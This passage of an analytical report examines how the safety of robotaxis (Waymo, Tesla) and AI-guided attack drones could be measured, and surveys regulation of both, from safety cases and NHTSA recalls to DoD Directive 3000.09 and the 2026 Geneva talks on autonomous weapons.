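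SFist's *Report as Waymo works to solve problems it creates new ones* (2026) lists further cases from the review, including close calls with schoolchildren and wheelchair users. Police also had to deal with stalled cars and passengers who had fallen asleep drunk. A cyclist is suing Waymo over brain and spinal injuries. She says she suffered them in a collision with its cars while they were blocking a bike lane. The crash figures would include such a collision, but they would omit most of the other incidents, as well as the times Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses.

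Waymo told CNN that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its rides, which number more than half a million a week. That is true of the recorded incidents, but nobody knows how many went unrecorded. Suppose CNN found 500 incidents in a year of 26 million rides. That would be one for every 52,000 rides if those were all of them, but one for every 520 if only one in a hundred appeared in public records. CNN reports that federal and state rules don't require Waymo to track near misses fully, and SFist says that Arizona failed to pass a bill that would have made companies report them.

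Nobody has comparable numbers for people either. Human drivers cross double yellow lines every day, and cities rarely record it. CNN's review is therefore good evidence of the kinds of mistakes the cars make, but it can't show whether they make more mistakes than people do. Near misses would still be worth counting, because they are much more common than crashes and can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

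The crash figures leave out two other kinds of harm. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match the way police count vehicles, so its rate omits a crash in which a driver swerves round a stopped Waymo car and hits a lorry. A car can also injure someone by braking, without any crash. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a TechCrunch investigation of workplace injury records, which found dozens of injuries, including sprains and whiplash, among test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2025. Sudden stops were the most common cause. Those cars were still in testing, so passengers in the public service may have a smoother ride.

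### Tesla's record

Waymo is the only American company whose record supports this kind of analysis. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and IIHS says that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common measure for comparing the companies' safety claims.

Electrek put Tesla's total distance without a supervisor at about 380,000 miles by late July 2026. Human drivers in the IIHS study would have had about 1.5 police-reportable crashes over that distance. Even if Tesla had had none, that would have proved little, because ordinary drivers would get that far without one about one time in five. By the formula above, Tesla would need about 740,000 miles without such a crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Its fleet has grown since July and may have driven that far, but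 its crash count would also have to be comparable with the human figure.

Tesla reported four crashes of driverless Cybercabs over two months, but the crash rate depends on how far the cars drove. If they drove 200,000 miles, they had 20 crashes per million miles, which would be alarming. If they drove two million, the rate was two per million, which might be better than average, depending on how many of the crashes a human driver would have reported. A human driver probably wouldn't have reported hitting a pothole at 5 mph.

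Engadget says that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin. This may be true, but the comparison is weak for the same reasons, and because supervisors aboard the early cars may have prevented some crashes.

Engadget also mentions a federal investigation of how Tesla's self-driving software performs in poor visibility, apparently the one into its Level 2 system. The findings could matter for the Cybercab too, but investigators look for defects, which can exist whatever the crash rate is.

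### The claimed success of guided drones

Attack drones have no equivalent of the police report. The best-known figure comes from the CSIS report on Ukraine's use of AI, which says autonomous guidance raises the share of strikes that succeed from 10–20% to 70–80%. If that is right, an army that needed an average of five to ten drones per hit now needs fewer than one and a half.

A large improvement is plausible because terminal guidance steers the drone on its final approach, where jamming most often cuts the link to the operator. But CSIS doesn't say how many flights the percentages are based on, and the officials and manufacturers it interviewed had a war effort or products to promote.

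A hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose 100 guided drones take off. Jamming and faults bring down 30 on the way, 20 find nothing to attack, and 50 lock onto a target. Of those 50, 40 hit it. The hit rate is 40% of launches or 80% of lock-ons. If ordinary drones hit with 15% of launches, guidance has made each launch nearly three times as effective. Comparing the 15% with the 80% would wrongly suggest an improvement of more than five times.

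Even with the same denominator, the two groups of drones may differ in other ways. An army may give its scarce guided drones to its best crews, or save them for large vehicles in the open. The guided drones may also have better cameras and batteries. Any of these differences would raise the guided drones' success rate even if the software had no effect.

Ukraine's defence ministry has also claimed a tenfold increase in successful AI-guided strikes, which is a count, not a rate. If the army made 100 successful strikes with 200 guided drones in one period and 1,000 with 4,000 in a later one, successes would have risen tenfold while the success rate fell from 50% to 25%. The claim is reasonable evidence that the army is using many more of these drones, but not that they have become more reliable.

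Neither claim includes a count of wrong targets. If a drone locks onto a civilian van and hits it, its guidance has worked, and the strike might count as a success in a tally of hits. If the video ended before impact, the crew may not know what the drone hit. Some crews may leave such flights out of the tally, and others may assume the drone hit its target.

### A fair test of a drone

A useful measurement would start by recording every launch before anyone knows how the flight ended. Each flight would then go into a category such as hitting the intended target, missing, hitting something else, breaking off or ending unseen. A second drone could film the result, and people outside the unit and the company could classify it.

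An army could measure what the software contributes by fitting drones of the same model with guidance and switching it on for a random half of the flights. If the true rates were near 15% and 75%, 20 flights of each kind would usually show a difference. Commanders may reasonably refuse to send out drones with a useful feature turned off. They could instead choose at random which units get new guidance modules first, since there are rarely enough for everyone.

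The rate of wrong targets would take much longer to measure. The formula for death-free miles works here too, with strikes in place of miles. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one strike in 100 hits the wrong target, an army would need about 300 strikes in a row with no such mistake. For one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. It would also have to know what every drone hit. If no one saw what 15 of the 300 strikes hit, all 15 could have hit the wrong target, which would be 5% of the total.

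Those strikes would also have to resemble the ones the army plans to make, so hits on tanks at the front would not show how reliable a drone would be on a road full of civilian traffic. If the enemy repaints its lorries or the developers retrain the network, the count has to start again, much as Koopman wants for cars.

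## What must be shown before a machine may decide

Regulators and generals often have to approve a machine before it has a long enough record to judge it by. A new driverless taxi has no crash rate yet, and a drone whose developers retrained its network last week has no record of strikes with the new version. They have to rely on tests, the machine's design and experience with similar machines.

### A safety case for one rule

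Engineers combine such evidence in a safety case. They make a claim about how safe the machine is for a particular use, break that claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and give evidence for each. Nuclear and railway companies have written safety cases for decades, and an American standard from 2020, UL 4600, adapted the method to driverless vehicles.

A small example is the claim that a driverless taxi never passes a school bus while the bus's signals are on.

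| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises active signals | Recall on recorded buses, including in rain and low sun | A hidden or unusual signal |
| It stays stopped until they end | Closed-loop tests of the current software | Another rule that tells it to move |
| If unsure, it gets the right answer | Error rate of the remote staff | A wrong "No" |

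Waymo's cars failed at the second step in 2025, when their software decided the cars were blocking the bus. They failed at the third step in January 2026, when an agent gave a wrong answer. More pictures of buses would have improved only the first step.

A company is most likely to neglect the third column, because it usually writes the safety case for its own product and wants approval. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed serious dangers and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

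A safety case also covers only a particular version of the software. After the update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, rechecking only whether the cars recognized buses would not have revealed the fault.

### Approval and correction

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve driving software before it goes on the road. The agency oversees the software mainly after release. Companies must report serious crashes of driverless cars within days and many lesser ones monthly. A maker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and repair the vehicles for free, usually through a remote update if the fault is in the software. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself.

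This approach uses evidence from real streets, but the public bears the risk while that evidence is collected. Waymo's repair for the school bus fault began reaching cars 11 weeks after the faulty software came out. None of the illegal passes that Waymo linked to the fault led to a collision, so a system based only on crash reports would have missed them.

States can also require permits. After the Cruise crash in 2023, California suspended the company's whole driverless permit. Rules adopted in April 2026 let the state impose more targeted restrictions, and its November order against Waymo covers only freeways. The order bans carrying passengers and testing without a driver there, and according to CBS News it lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The burden of proof is therefore on Waymo, whereas NHTSA would have to establish a defect before ordering a recall.

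A regulator can impose a narrow restriction sooner than a broad one, because a narrow one does less damage to the company and its passengers if it is mistaken. But a narrow restriction works only if the danger stays within the restricted area. Waymo's cars still encounter roadworks on ordinary streets, where lower speeds reduce the danger to workers but don't make cones easier to interpret.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a car before it may legally drive itself, and makes a company responsible for how it drives. The safety principles under the Act must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver. British courts already use nearly the same words to decide whether a person drove carelessly. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of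 2027.

Engineers still have to turn those words into a test. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for Level 3 systems on motorways, describes a careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, that driver travels about 19 metres before starting to brake. A system should avoid any collision that the modelled driver would avoid. This test is easy to apply, but it measures only reactions. In Santa Monica, the dispute was about whether a careful driver would have slowed down before the child appeared. A test for that has to include the queue of parents and the time of day.

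In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation that would cover automated driving systems in general. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, tests, and monitoring once the cars are in use. The working party's parent body scheduled a vote for June. A new regulation takes at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one cannot yet bind any country in December 2026. Countries that apply it will recognise one another's approvals. The United States does not belong to that arrangement, so the working party prepared a parallel text for countries where manufacturers certify their own cars.

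Approval before use would probably not have caught the freeway fault, since Waymo's cars drove on freeways for five months before the first reported trouble with closures. It could more easily have caught the conflict between two rules at a school bus, because a test with a stationary bus would show it. The British law and the UN draft combine approval with compulsory monitoring afterwards, which therefore looks better than either method alone.

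### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon also combines approval with later monitoring for weapons, but it does both itself. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator. After the first operational tests, engineers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features.

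Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy are part of both groups. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first round and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, the officials verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

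Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, including drones with terminal guidance.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

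So the guidance systems that Ukraine tested in September 2026 would not need senior review under American rules if a pilot always chose the target. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text from the U.S. Congress, sets out notification requirements for such waivers.

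The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the services to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. Showing that a weapon meets even a modest limit would take hundreds of strikes, and the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish such results.

The directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved, but it does not define "substantially". This makes it unclear when a retrained weapon needs another review. If an enemy keeps repainting its lorries and the drones' recogniser is retrained each time, reviewing every version would leave the drones out of date, but exempting every version could eventually put a very different recogniser into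 service under the original approval.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon may then operate without a human in the loop. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that, contrary to many news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

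The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that act without further human intervention, and it sets out how to approve them. Pentagon officials often describe the policy differently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which may be true of current practice but not of the text.

### An overdue revision

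On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December, so any changes are unknown. The update is most likely delayed, since the Pentagon published earlier versions, but it may have been issued quietly, as the Pentagon's targeting doctrine was in April.

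In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the revision would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He has a point, since a drone that attacks its own side is useless to an army, but that incentive protects American soldiers better than it protects civilians near the enemy.

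The Pentagon has begun to reorganise without waiting for the new rules. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and other autonomous systems should start operating by October 2027.

Bloomberg obtained and revealed the targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg's article, carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter on future targeting. The chapter envisions moving from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the document does not provide them.

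That chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapon. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. Still, a person who monitors actions that software initiates is "on the loop", and the Patriot crews of 2003 showed that someone in that role may be able to do little in a minute.

### Where a weapon system ends

The directive applies to weapon systems, but analysts disagree about whether that includes the software that directs them. For example, a program in a command post might choose a lorry as a target and send a drone to hit it, in which case the program has selected the target, not the drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the program should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Otherwise an army could avoid the review by moving the choice of target from the drone to another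 computer.

This argument is convincing, but CSIS would extend the review to any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a database that supplies an old address for a school. Bad data can kill people, but a review designed for weapons would then have to cover much of the military's software.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the Pentagon to clarify its terms rather than overhaul them. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Tan imagines a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose. The answer determines whether the swarm needs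 senior review.

The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" is also a problem, because the directive has no such category. Early in 2026 the Pentagon took action against the AI company Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in such weapons. Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept any lawful use, which would leave the military to judge whether the technology was reliable enough.

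In June, a Senate committee tried to settle some of this in its draft of the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would write the reviews into law and require a way to stop each weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a central record of failures and near misses. The House version was less specific. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check the weapons, although the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds.

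### The Geneva mandate

International rules on autonomous weapons are further behind. On 21 November 2026, countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members, agreed at a review conference in Geneva to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons within two years. Anews reports that a group of government experts will develop it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference chair had proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, but some countries rejected the word "negotiate".

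Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked to start negotiations. Shortly before, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for them. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV quotes the Brazilian ambassador as saying that technology "is moving faster than diplomacy".

The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that summarises press reports. The United States holds that existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, and Russia has long taken a similar view. Diplomats accused Russia of filibustering in Geneva and said its procedural objections led to the cancellation of some sessions, while they credited the American delegates with seeking a compromise. These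 accounts come from unnamed participants but agree with what campaigners observed.

The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban would need a definition of "unpredictable" that a laboratory could test weapons against.

Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and Ukraine moved to leave it in 2025, during its war with Russia. A binding treaty without the main makers of armed drones would put pressure on them but would not control their weapons. They might sign a non-binding text, but they could then ignore it.

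### Evidence that outsiders can obtain

Either kind of agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would need to see a drone's software to tell whether it selects its own targets, and armies keep that software secret and can replace it in minutes.

With self-driving cars, outsiders can compare the crash reports that NHTSA publishes with records from police, passengers and injured people, which can contradict them. California can revoke a company's permit, so the company has a strong reason to cooperate even when the evidence is embarrassing.

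The Pentagon does not publish an equivalent record. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to identify weapons that had gone through the senior review, and DefenseScoop found them still largely silent in June 2026. Congress can look further through its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, which reported in October 2026 on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included weapons and other tools.

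KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises answers from one official on each of ten projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Monitoring is the step that would detect a recogniser going out of date. Some projects were at an early stage, however, and ten answers cannot represent 300 projects. The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

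The records that the Senate draft would require could help investigators, but only if the records survive the explosion or the drone can send a copy home despite jamming. If the drone belongs to an enemy, outsiders may have only the wreckage. Russia left the Zaporizhzhia computer unencrypted, but it can easily encrypt future ones.
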